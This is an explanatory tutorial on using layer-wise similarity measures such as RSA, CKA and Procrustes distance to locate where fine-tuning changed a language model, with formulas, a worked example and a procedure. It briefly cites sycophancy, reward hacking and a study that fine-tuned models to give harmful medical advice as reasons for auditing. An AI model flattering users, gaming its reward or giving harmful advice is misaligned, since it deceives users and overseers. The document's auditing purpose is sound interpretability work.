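# Using layer-by-layer similarity to find where fine-tuning changed a model

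## Why compare two versions of a model layer by layer?

Layer-by-layer similarity analysis is a way to find where further training changed a neural network. An analyst runs a fixed set of texts (the probe inputs) through a language model from before the training and the same model from after it, then scores how similar the two versions' internal states are at each layer. These scores make up a similarity profile. A dip in the profile marks a layer where the two versions represent the same texts differently. The comparison takes a few hundred forward passes, or runs of a text through the network, which is much less compute than most other ways of looking inside a model require.

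Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained. The model before fine-tuning is the base model, and the model after it is the fine-tuned model. "Base" is relative, so even a chat assistant is the base model if somebody trains it again, for instance on medical questions.

Much of the interest in these comparisons comes from AI safety. Companies fine-tune raw text predictors into assistants, and Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) note in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that many worrying behaviours emerge at this stage, such as sycophancy (flattering the user) and reward hacking (collecting the training reward without doing the task). They add that base models probably show some of these behaviours too, but with different triggers and at different rates. An auditor who knew which part of the network had changed could examine that part first.

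### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

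Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running sum at a token position is the residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ for the outputs of that layer's attention part and MLP,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits determine the probabilities for the next token. The model computes its intermediate vectors, called activations, anew for each text, using weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one text to the next.

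Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so anything layer 5 contributes is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of persistence in an 18-layer model. The paper examines features, which are directions in the activations that tend to stand for one concept. Most features peaked at a particular layer, and many stayed strong across most of the network. Their directions also drifted from layer to layer, so the later layers probably do more than pass the sum along. A difference between two models that begins in an early layer will therefore usually be visible in later layers too.

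### Kinds of fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, every weight in the network can move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA .$$

Here $B$ is tall and thin, and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension (the rank) is 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million in $W$. The person training the model can also restrict the additions to a few layers, and then knows in advance which weights will change.

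Developers can choose the training signal independently of whether they use LoRA or full fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, a reward function or a human rater scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of chat assistants commonly use both, one after the other.

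### Model diffing

A programmer reviewing a new version of some software reads only the diff, the list of changed lines. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks, so an auditor who has already examined one model would examine only how its successor differs from it. Lindsey and colleagues trace the problem to 2018 and the Clarity team at OpenAI, the interpretability group that Chris Olah led. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, the username of Evan Hubinger, 2019) gave an early public account, and Olah commented on the post that it described his views fairly accurately. Hubinger defined model diffing broadly, as any systematic comparison of models that describes their differences in terms of high-level concepts, and suggested using it to follow a single model through training.

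Later authors mostly use the term more narrowly, for the study of what fine-tuning changed inside a model. Dumas and colleagues argue that this should be easier than understanding a whole network, since fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training and has a more specific purpose. That seems right for a short LoRA run on one topic, but the argument is weaker for a model whose fine-tuning used a large share of the total computation.

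Some diffing methods use only the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' logits over many contexts and ranks the tokens that matter most to the fine-tuned model. This requires no choice of layer, but it describes what the model learned without showing where. Methods that look inside the network require choosing where to look. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a system that translates activations into plain language can also describe the effect of fine-tuning. It describes this approach as promising, provided that the relevant changes in activation space can be found.

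### The slower tools, and why they need a layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Many entries respond to a recognisable theme, such as requests for harmful instructions, so an analyst can label them. To compare two models of the same architecture, researchers can train an SAE on the difference between their activations, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. They can also train an SAE on the base model and then fine-tune the dictionary to see which features change, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*.

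A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. A feature whose direction has almost no length in the base model can appear to exist only in the fine-tuned model, even when both models have it. Dumas and colleagues found that most of the "chat-only" features in their first crosscoder were present in both models, and that the usual sparsity penalty had hidden them in the base model.

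In activation patching, the analyst records an activation in one run of a network, inserts it at the same place in another run, and checks whether the output changes. The two runs can use different models, so the analyst can insert an activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model and test whether the fine-tuned model's behaviour carries over.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) treats the network as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. It uses gradients to estimate how much patching each edge would change the model's result on a task, without running every patch. The estimates are approximate, so careful users confirm the edges with the largest estimated effects by actually patching them.

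A dictionary trained on the activations of layer 13 describes only layer 13. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model at the middle layer only, and Dumas and colleagues did the same with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The middle layer is a reasonable default, but the change of interest may be elsewhere. A crosscoder can span all the layers, but Lindsey and colleagues calculate that one covering $L$ layers needs as much training computation as $L$ separate SAEs with dictionaries of the same size. Patching is also hard to apply everywhere, because a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 1,600 places to insert a single residual-stream vector, not counting heads or combinations. EAP covers all layers at once, but the analyst must already have a task that measures the new behaviour. A similarity profile needs only probe inputs,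 so an analyst can compute it before choosing a layer or a task.

### An unusually easy pair

A fine-tuned model is easier to compare with its base model than two arbitrary networks are to compare with each other. It starts from the base model's weights, so the directions in the residual stream mostly keep their meaning. Standard fine-tuning also leaves the architecture unchanged, so layer 12 in one model corresponds to layer 12 in the other. If two models start from different random weights, the 300th number in a layer of one has no particular connection to the 300th number in a layer of the other, and the models may not even have the same number of layers.

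The Claude comparison supports the last point. Of the crosscoder's one million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model. Nearly all the shared features pointed in closely similar directions in both models. For a few thousand, the match was poor or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features represent old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way. They describe these results as preliminary. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found a similar pattern in smaller models of the same type, with most shared features aligned and a broad tail of exceptions.

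Dumas and colleagues demonstrated this less formally by replacing the layers of the Gemma base model, one by one, with the corresponding layers of the chat model. The hybrid's behaviour shifted smoothly from that of the base model to that of the chat model, and it began to follow instructions once half the layers had been replaced. When asked who had trained them, hybrids with only the early layers replaced named OpenAI and ChatGPT. The answer changed to Google only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. Layers with unrelated coordinates would be unlikely to work together this well.

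Because the two versions nearly share coordinates, subtracting one's activation from the other's also gives a meaningful difference, whereas between unrelated models it would give noise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method by Minder and colleagues that computes this difference at a given layer and token position. The method then adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream during generation, which pushes the output towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

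### Where the similarity approach came from

The method goes back to a philosophical dispute about networks that shared no coordinates. Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are positions in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could tell whether two spaces were alike without knowing that their dimensions meant the same thing. Laakso and Cottrell answered in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), and again in a 2000 journal article, that the dimensions need not match, because one can measure the distances between all pairs of inputs within each network and then correlate the two sets of distances. They tried this on small networks that sorted colour samples into five categories. Networks with the same input encoding but different random starting weights reached correlations above 0.87.

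Neuroscientists had the same kind of problem, because a voxel in a brain scan has no counterpart among the units of a computer model. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed comparing tables of dissimilarities between stimuli, and the method took the paper's name, usually shortened to RSA. Gauthier and Levy applied it to fine-tuned language models in 2019, in a study mainly about brain data. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues then focused on comparing models before and after fine-tuning in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, on three language tasks and scored each layer's similarity to its counterpart in the base model over 5,000 tokens. They found most of the change near the output.

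### Activations, weights and behaviour

"Where did fine-tuning change the model?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may differ. It can mean where the activations differ, which a similarity profile measures for the probe inputs the analyst chose. It can mean where the weights changed, which the analyst can find by subtracting the weight matrices, without running any text. Or it can mean which part of the network produces the new behaviour, which requires intervening on the network and observing the output.

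If a developer adds a LoRA adapter only to layer 10 of a 32-layer model, only that layer's weights change. The activations can differ at every layer from 10 to 32, because the residual stream carries the new contribution upwards, and the difference may well be largest at layer 25 if the layers in between amplify it. The changed behaviour may depend on an attention head at layer 18 whose weights are unchanged but which now receives an input it never received before. Layers 10, 25 and 18 can therefore each be a correct answer to where fine-tuning changed the model, depending on whether the question is about weights, activations or behaviour.

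Merchant and colleagues froze the lowest layers during fine-tuning in some experiments, and they point out that this fixes the similarity of those layers at 1. So if two models' activations on the same input first differ at layer 10, some weight at or below layer 10 must have changed. But matching activations don't prove that the weights are unchanged, because a changed weight may have no effect on the activations for any of the probe inputs.

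Inferring behaviour from activations is the step that needs the most care. Merchant and colleagues write that RSA alone does not show whether a change matters for the model's behaviour, and they used the freezing experiments to test that separately. Tools that need more compute have the same problem. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the features that a crosscoder assigns to one model reflect a different way of processing information or a more superficial difference in representation.

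## How is the similarity of two layers computed?

To compare the two models at a given layer, the analyst runs $n$ probe inputs through the base model and records the residual-stream vector for each input, taken at one token position or averaged over several. These vectors are the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix $X$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each vector. Running the same inputs through the fine-tuned model gives a matrix $Y$ of the same shape, with each row matching the same input as in $X$. A similarity measure turns $X$ and $Y$ into one number, and repeating this at every layer gives the similarity profile.

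*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines 53 ways to compare two networks, some using activations and some using outputs. The measures that use activations differ largely in which changes to the activations do not affect the score. Three changes matter most here. A rotation replaces $X$ with $XQ$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or a reflection), so the cloud of points keeps its shape. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number $a$. A constant shift adds the same vector $b$ to every row.

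A measure that reacted to rotation would be useless for comparing networks that share no coordinates. A base model and its fine-tuned version do share coordinates, so ignoring rotation is a choice, and it can miss changes that affect later layers. Those layers read the residual stream along particular directions. If fine-tuning rotates the activations at layer 12, layer 13 reads something different from them unless its weights have rotated to match. Klabunde and colleagues give a similar example from word embeddings, where an axis may run from "bright" to "dark" and treating rotated versions as equivalent makes no sense.

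Ignoring uniform scaling is mostly harmless because most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before passing it to each attention or MLP block. A longer vector still has some effect, since what later layers add is smaller relative to it.

Ignoring a constant shift is the riskiest of the three. Fine-tuning can shift every activation towards the topic of the training data, and that may be the change an auditor wants to find. The steering method of Minder and colleagues relies on such a shift.

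### Representational similarity analysis

RSA never compares a base activation with a fine-tuned activation. It compares distances. The analyst first computes the distance between every pair of inputs within the base model, for instance the Euclidean distance

$$D^X_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert ,$$

where $x_i$ is row $i$ of $X$. The same calculation on $Y$ gives a second table, $D^Y$. Both tables are symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so the analyst keeps only the entries below the diagonal and lists them as one long vector, $v(D)$. For 500 inputs, that vector has 124,750 entries. The score is the correlation between the two lists:

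$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(v(D^X),\, v(D^Y)\big).$$

The score is near 1 if texts that were close together in the base model are still close together in the fine-tuned model, and distant texts are still distant.

This recipe can use different distances and types of correlation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used one minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors as the distance, and compared the tables with Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances. Laakso and Cottrell had correlated the distances themselves.

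The choice of distance determines which changes to a layer's activations leave the score unaffected. Rotating the activations or shifting them all by a constant leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. Scaling them uniformly multiplies every distance by the same factor, which doesn't affect a correlation. RSA with Euclidean distance therefore gives the same score after any of these three changes.

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Unlike Euclidean distance, it can change when the same vector is added to both, because the angle is measured from the origin. For example, the activations $(1,0,-1)$ and $(-1,0,1)$ point in opposite directions and have a cosine distance of 2. Adding $(10,0,-10)$ to both gives $(11,0,-11)$ and $(9,0,-9)$, which point the same way and have a cosine distance of 0. The Euclidean distance is 2.83 in both cases. RSA with cosine distance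 is therefore sensitive to a constant shift, though rotating or scaling the activations doesn't affect it.

Correlation distance is cosine distance computed after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own coordinates. The two vectors above already have a mean of zero, so their correlation distance also drops from 2 to 0. Correlation distance is invariant to a shift only when the shift adds the same number to every coordinate, although Klabunde and colleagues list RSA in its original form as invariant to shifts generally. Most rotations also change correlation distance, because they change the mean of a vector's coordinates. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes RSA as sensitive to rotation, which is true of RSA with correlation distance but not with Euclidean or cosine distance.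 Readers therefore need to know which distance a paper used to compute RSA.

Cosine RSA's sensitivity to shifts can be useful when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, but the score alone can't distinguish a shift from a real rearrangement of the inputs. Computing Euclidean RSA as well helps tell them apart. If cosine RSA drops at a layer while Euclidean RSA stays near 1, the inputs have kept their distances from one another, and a common shift is the likely explanation.

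### Linear centred kernel alignment

CKA replaces the table of distances with a table of inner products:

$$K = XX^{\top}, \qquad K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j , \qquad L = YY^{\top}.$$

An entry is large when two activations are long and point the same way. The next step centres each table. The analyst subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table. In matrix form,

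$$\tilde K = HKH, \qquad \tilde L = HLH, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. Subtracting the average activation from every row of $X$ before multiplying gives the same result. The score is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}} .$$

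*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, with each table treated as a single long vector. The cosine runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means the two tables are the same up to a constant factor.

Rotating the activations by $Q$ does not change linear CKA, because $(XQ)(XQ)^{\top} = XQQ^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. Centring removes any constant shift, and the denominator removes any overall scale. Linear CKA therefore detects only changes in how the inputs' activations are positioned relative to one another between the base and fine-tuned models.

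Linear CKA compares two activations by their plain inner product. Other functions can replace it, such as a Gaussian of the distance between the activations, but Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA for neural networks in 2019, saw no large difference in their results. Murphy and colleagues call the linear version "virtually ubiquitous". They recommend a debiased formula, because even random matrices can score near 1 under the standard one when coordinates far outnumber inputs.

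### How RSA and CKA are related

Squared distances and inner products carry nearly the same information:

$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}.$$

We can centre the table of squared distances the way CKA centres $K$. Subtracting row means removes $K_{ii}$, which is constant along row $i$, and subtracting column means removes $K_{jj}$, which is constant down column $j$. This leaves $-2\tilde K$. The factor $-2$ appears in both models' tables and cancels in the score. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine between two centred tables of squared Euclidean distances.

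Pearson correlation is also a cosine, taken after subtracting the mean from each list, so Euclidean RSA with Pearson correlation has nearly the same form as CKA. However, RSA uses plain distances, while CKA in effect uses squared ones, which gives more weight to inputs that lie far from the rest. RSA subtracts one overall mean, while CKA subtracts a mean for each row and column. CKA also keeps the diagonal, which RSA leaves out. After centring, the diagonal measures how far each input lies from the average of all inputs.

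Both scores depend only on the distances between inputs within each model. If fine-tuning leaves all those distances unchanged, both scores are 1. If the distances change, the three details can make the two scores very different.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance takes a more direct route. It rotates one set of activations onto the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

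$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\,\lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}\,.$$

The minimum is over all orthogonal matrices $Q$. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The best rotation is $Q = UV^{\top}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^{\top}Y$, so no search is necessary. Since this is a distance, 0 means identical up to rotation and larger values mean less similar, whereas larger RSA and CKA values mean more similar.

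Rotating the activations does not change this raw Procrustes distance, but scaling or shifting them does. Many users therefore subtract the average activation from each matrix and then scale each matrix to a Frobenius norm of 1. None of the three changes affects the normalised distance, which ranges from 0 to $\sqrt 2$. Klabunde and colleagues report that the choice of normalisation strongly affects how well the measure performs in published tests. They also show that the distance between two random sets of activations grows with the number of coordinates.

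The link to CKA is simple. Write $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ for the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ after centring. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}, \qquad d_{\text{norm}}^2 = 2 - \frac{2\sum_k \sigma_k}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}.$$

CKA squares the singular values, so the few strongest shared directions dominate it. Procrustes distance adds up the singular values without squaring them, so weaker directions affect it more.

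Procrustes distance has two properties that are useful for studying fine-tuning. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the base model to the final model can't exceed the distance from the base model to an intermediate checkpoint plus the distance from that checkpoint to the final model. CKA doesn't guarantee this. The analyst can also compute the distance without rotation by setting $Q$ to the identity matrix. If allowing rotation makes the distance much smaller, a good part of the change at that layer may have been a rotation. This inference requires many inputs, because with fewer inputs than coordinates, the best rotation will partly align even unrelated activations.

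### Two relatives: CCA and CKNNA

Older papers often use canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds a weighted sum of the coordinates of $X$ and a weighted sum of the coordinates of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Any invertible linear map leaves the result unchanged, even one that stretches some directions and squashes others. Klabunde and colleagues describe the dispute over whether this is desirable. Raghu and colleagues argued that it is, because a following linear layer could undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues objected that when there are more coordinates than inputs, all activations of full rank count as equivalent. A comparison that uses a few hundred texts and several thousand coordinates has this problem, and plain CCA would typically return a perfect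 score at every layer. A variant called SVCCA first discards the directions with little variance, and its result is unchanged only by rotation, scaling and shifts.

CKNNA is a version of CKA restricted to close neighbours. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set $\alpha(i,j)=1$ when inputs $i$ and $j$ are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models, and $\alpha(i,j)=0$ otherwise. Then

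$$\mathrm{CKNNA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,\tilde K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,\tilde L_{ij}^2}} .$$

Like CKA, this measure is unaffected by rotation and scaling, and it is also unaffected by shifts if the method of finding neighbours is. It is meant to show whether texts that were close together have stayed close, even if the overall layout has changed. In this form of the formula, a pair that was close in the base model but has drifted apart drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. If an implementation instead uses each model's own neighbours in the two denominator terms, such a pair lowers the score.

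Shenfeld and colleagues applied CKNNA to models fine-tuned by either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, matched for accuracy on the new task. On random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to that task, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. These two scores are comparable because the measure and inputs are the same. However, the score is labeled CKA in the plot's caption, and 0.56 is not comparable to an ordinary CKA score from another paper because CKNNA measures a different quantity.

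### Comparing each input with itself

Because a base model and its fine-tuned version share coordinates, an analyst can also do the obvious thing and compare $x_i$ directly with $y_i$. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, defines the drift at layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathrm{drift}_\ell = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(x_i, y_i\big).$$

Cosine similarity is unaffected by changes in vector length, even when they differ between inputs, but it is affected by rotations and constant shifts. The alternative is the norm of the difference, $\lVert y_i - x_i\rVert$, which reflects any change, including a change in length. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so comparisons across layers should divide the norm of the difference by $\lVert x_i\rVert$.

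Both measures detect changes that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance are designed to ignore. They also give a separate value for each input, so the analyst can list the texts whose activations moved most. However, they don't show whether the inputs have moved closer together or farther apart, and a few very large coordinates can dominate both measures.

Nabi's results show why rotation matters when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. The study compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with a public checkpoint fine-tuned using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. In each model, Nabi used 400 prompts to find the direction in activation space that best separated mathematics problems from factual questions. Both models separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the cosine between the two models' directions averaged only about 0.45 across layers. A similarity measure that ignores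 rotation might barely detect this change, although Nabi leaves the comparison with CKA to future work. Because Nabi did not train the fine-tuned checkpoint, some of the difference may also come from parts of its training other than GRPO.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and there are four probe inputs. The base activations are $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which form a square standing on one corner. Fine-tuning triples the first coordinate, so the activations become $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, stretching the square into a long, flat diamond.

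For linear CKA, both sets already have a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing. The base table $K$ has eight non-zero entries, all 1 or $-1$. In the fine-tuned table $L$, the four entries that involve only the first two inputs are 9 or $-9$, and the four that involve only the last two are still 1 or $-1$. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding gives $4\times 9 + 4\times 1 = 40$. The sums of squares are 8 and $4\times 81 + 4\times 1 = 328$. So

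$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{40}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{328}} \approx 0.78 .$$

Euclidean RSA compares the distances between the six pairs of inputs. In the base model, the two diagonals of the square have length 2 and the four sides have length 1.41. After fine-tuning, one diagonal is 6, the other stays 2, and the sides are 3.16. The Pearson correlation between $(2, 2, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41)$ and $(6, 2, 3.16, 3.16, 3.16, 3.16)$ is about 0.32. Squaring the distances first, as CKA in effect does, raises it to 0.45. The rest of the gap to CKA's 0.78 comes from differences in centring and in how the two methods treat the diagonal of the table.

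For normalised Procrustes distance, $X^{\top}Y$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 6 and 2, so its nuclear norm is 8. The Frobenius norms of $X$ and $Y$ are 2 and $\sqrt{20}$. Hence

$$d_{\text{norm}} = \sqrt{2 - \frac{2\times 8}{2\sqrt{20}}} \approx 0.46 .$$

The best rotation here is no rotation at all.

If fine-tuning instead rotates the base activations by 90 degrees, each vector ends up at a right angle to where it was, so the mean per-input cosine is 0. The distances between inputs don't change, so CKA and RSA are 1 and Procrustes distance is 0. The table also includes tripling every coordinate and adding $(2,0)$ to every activation.

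| Measure | First coordinate tripled | Rotated by 90° | Everything tripled | $(2,0)$ added to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, Euclidean, Pearson | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, Euclidean, Spearman | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, cosine, Pearson | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes, normalised (0 = same) | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean per-input cosine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
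| Mean difference norm (0 = same) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |

The scores in the first column range from 1 ("nothing changed") to 0 ("nothing in common"). Spearman RSA is 0 because the two diagonals tied as the longest distances in the base model, but now one is the longest and the other is the shortest, and the two effects cancel. Cosine RSA and the per-input cosine are both 1 because each of these four vectors lies along an axis, so the stretch changes lengths but not angles. An input at $(1,1)$ would have moved to $(3,1)$, which would have lowered both scores. CCA is 1 because stretching a coordinate is an invertible linear map.

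### What a single score means

Scores from different measures cannot be compared with each other. In the example, the same change in the same four activations gives a CKA of 0.78 and an RSA of 0.32, so a study that reports a CKA of 0.78 has not necessarily found a smaller change than one that reports an RSA of 0.32. Klabunde and colleagues report that different measures can also give materially different results for the same pair of models, so the problem is not limited to toy examples. They cite the ReSi benchmark, in which none of the more than 20 measures tested performed consistently well across vision, language and graph models.

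There is also no fixed value of any one measure at which a layer counts as changed, partly because the scale is hard to interpret. Klabunde and colleagues note that a cosine of 0.95, which sounds nearly identical, still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. By the same conversion, the CKA of 0.78 is an angle of about 39 degrees between the two tables.

The choice of inputs matters at least as much. In the worked example, CKA would have been 1 if the probe set had held only the first two inputs, because tripling the first coordinate would have scaled their activations uniformly. It would also have been 1 with only the last two inputs, whose activations did not change. CKA falls below 1 only when the set contains both kinds of input. A high score can also come from the inputs rather than the models. Klabunde and colleagues describe work by Cui and colleagues in which two random networks got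 higher RSA and CKA scores than two networks trained for the same task, because similar inputs produce similar activations in early layers whatever the network has learned.

A difference of 0 or a perfect similarity score means that the two layers' activations match, apart from any changes the measure ignores. Any other score has to be compared with another from the same measure on the same inputs, such as that of a neighbouring layer or a control fine-tune. For example, a CKA of 0.97 at layer 20 is a dip if the surrounding layers score 0.999, but unremarkable if they score 0.96.

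## How is a first pass run, and what does it cost?

The analyst makes most of the decisions in a first pass before running either model, including which texts to use and which token's activation will represent each one. The running example uses a 32-layer model with 4,096 coordinates per activation, and 500 texts of about 200 tokens each.

### Choosing the probe inputs

It helps to use three sets of probe inputs. The first is general text, such as web pages and everyday chatbot conversations, which shows how far the model has drifted on material unrelated to the fine-tuning. The second is text from the fine-tuning domain, which shows how the model changed on the subject it was trained on. This set should exclude the training examples, since the model may have memorised them. The third is text that brings out the new behaviour. If no probe input brings it out, the profile may not show it.

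General text is easy to find. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, trained crosscoders partly on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. A few hundred samples from each would be enough for a first pass.

Each set of inputs should get its own profile. If the analyst mixes computer code with medical questions, the largest distances will be between code and medicine. Those two groups are far apart in both models, so CKA will be close to 1 even if fine-tuning has rearranged the medical questions among themselves.

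Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, fine-tuned four open models with LoRA to give harmful medical advice, then compared each with its base model on a narrow set of 150 prompts asking for medical advice. This is a sensible way to look for one known behaviour, but testing whether the change extends to other subjects requires a general set of prompts.

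Running a prompt alone captures only the model's state before the answer begins, but many behaviours appear partway through an answer. The analyst can add a fixed answer to each prompt and run the combined text through both models. Kassem and colleagues built part of their training data this way, with the base model writing half of the answers and the fine-tuned model the other half. Both models must read the same text, because if each reads only its own answer, the activations will differ because of the words.

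### Choosing the token position

A 200-token text produces 200 activations at each layer, but the matrices $X$ and $Y$ need one row per text. That row is usually either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens.

In a decoder, the type of transformer behind nearly all chatbots, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token for decoders. For encoders such as BERT, where information flows in both directions, it uses the classifier token, a special token at the start of every input.

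Averaging over token positions is less sensitive to how a text ends. *ParaBridge* (2026) does this when comparing a speech model with its fine-tuned version. However, a change at one token out of 200 contributes only 1/200 of its size to the average. It is best to leave out the first token, because in many models its activation vector is far longer than all the others.

Chat prompts need extra care because they usually end with template tokens, which mark whose turn it is to speak. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most features specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were active mainly on template tokens. A profile taken at the last token of a chat prompt may therefore look quite different from one averaged over the user's words, so it is worth computing both. For Llama models, Minder and colleagues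 replaced several template tokens with ordinary ones because some of the template tokens had very different embeddings.

### Running the comparison

1. Load both models at the same numerical precision, with dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) disabled. Tokenise each text once and give both models the same tokens.
2. Run every text through both models. Save the chosen activation from the residual stream before the first layer and after each layer, which makes 33 levels for a 32-layer model.
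3. At each level, put the base activations in $X$ and the fine-tuned activations in $Y$, with the texts in the same order, and compute the score.
4. Plot one minus the score against the layer number, so that larger values mean more change.

A logarithmic vertical axis usually helps. *ParaBridge* reports CKA above 0.998 at every layer up to 46 in a 48-layer model, and differences that small would be invisible on an axis from 0 to 1.

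Layer numbers can cause confusion because most software counts from zero. Minder and colleagues say their activations come from layer 13 of 26, but they took them from the module with index 13, which is the fourteenth layer. Some libraries also apply the model's final normalisation to the last activation they return, so the last point on the curve measures something different from the rest. Recording each layer's output directly is safer.

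The same forward passes can also provide the attention and MLP outputs at each layer, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$. These help because the residual stream carries an early change through all the later layers. If the residual stream differs from layer 10 upwards but the MLP outputs differ only at layers 10 and 11, it makes sense to check those two MLPs first. However, an MLP with unchanged weights will still produce a different output if its input has changed.

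Before interpreting small values, the analyst should compare the base model with itself, using a different batch size for the second run. Any difference is rounding error, so a dip of that size in the real profile is not evidence that fine-tuning changed the model.

### A false zero at the first layer

Ogawa and colleagues got a misleading result with RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. They were using CKA for another purpose, comparing each layer's input with its output within one model to decide which layers to fine-tune. The first layer's similarity was close to 0 on every task, which would suggest that this layer transforms the text more than any other.

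The cause was the classifier token. This token is the same for every text, and no information has moved between positions before the first layer, so all rows of the matrix are identical. Centring turns them into zeros, which makes both the numerator and the denominator of CKA 0. Depending on how the software handles the division, it then returns 0, an error or a meaningless number. Ogawa and colleagues excluded the first layer from their selection, which changed average performance by less than 0.2 percentage points in their tests.

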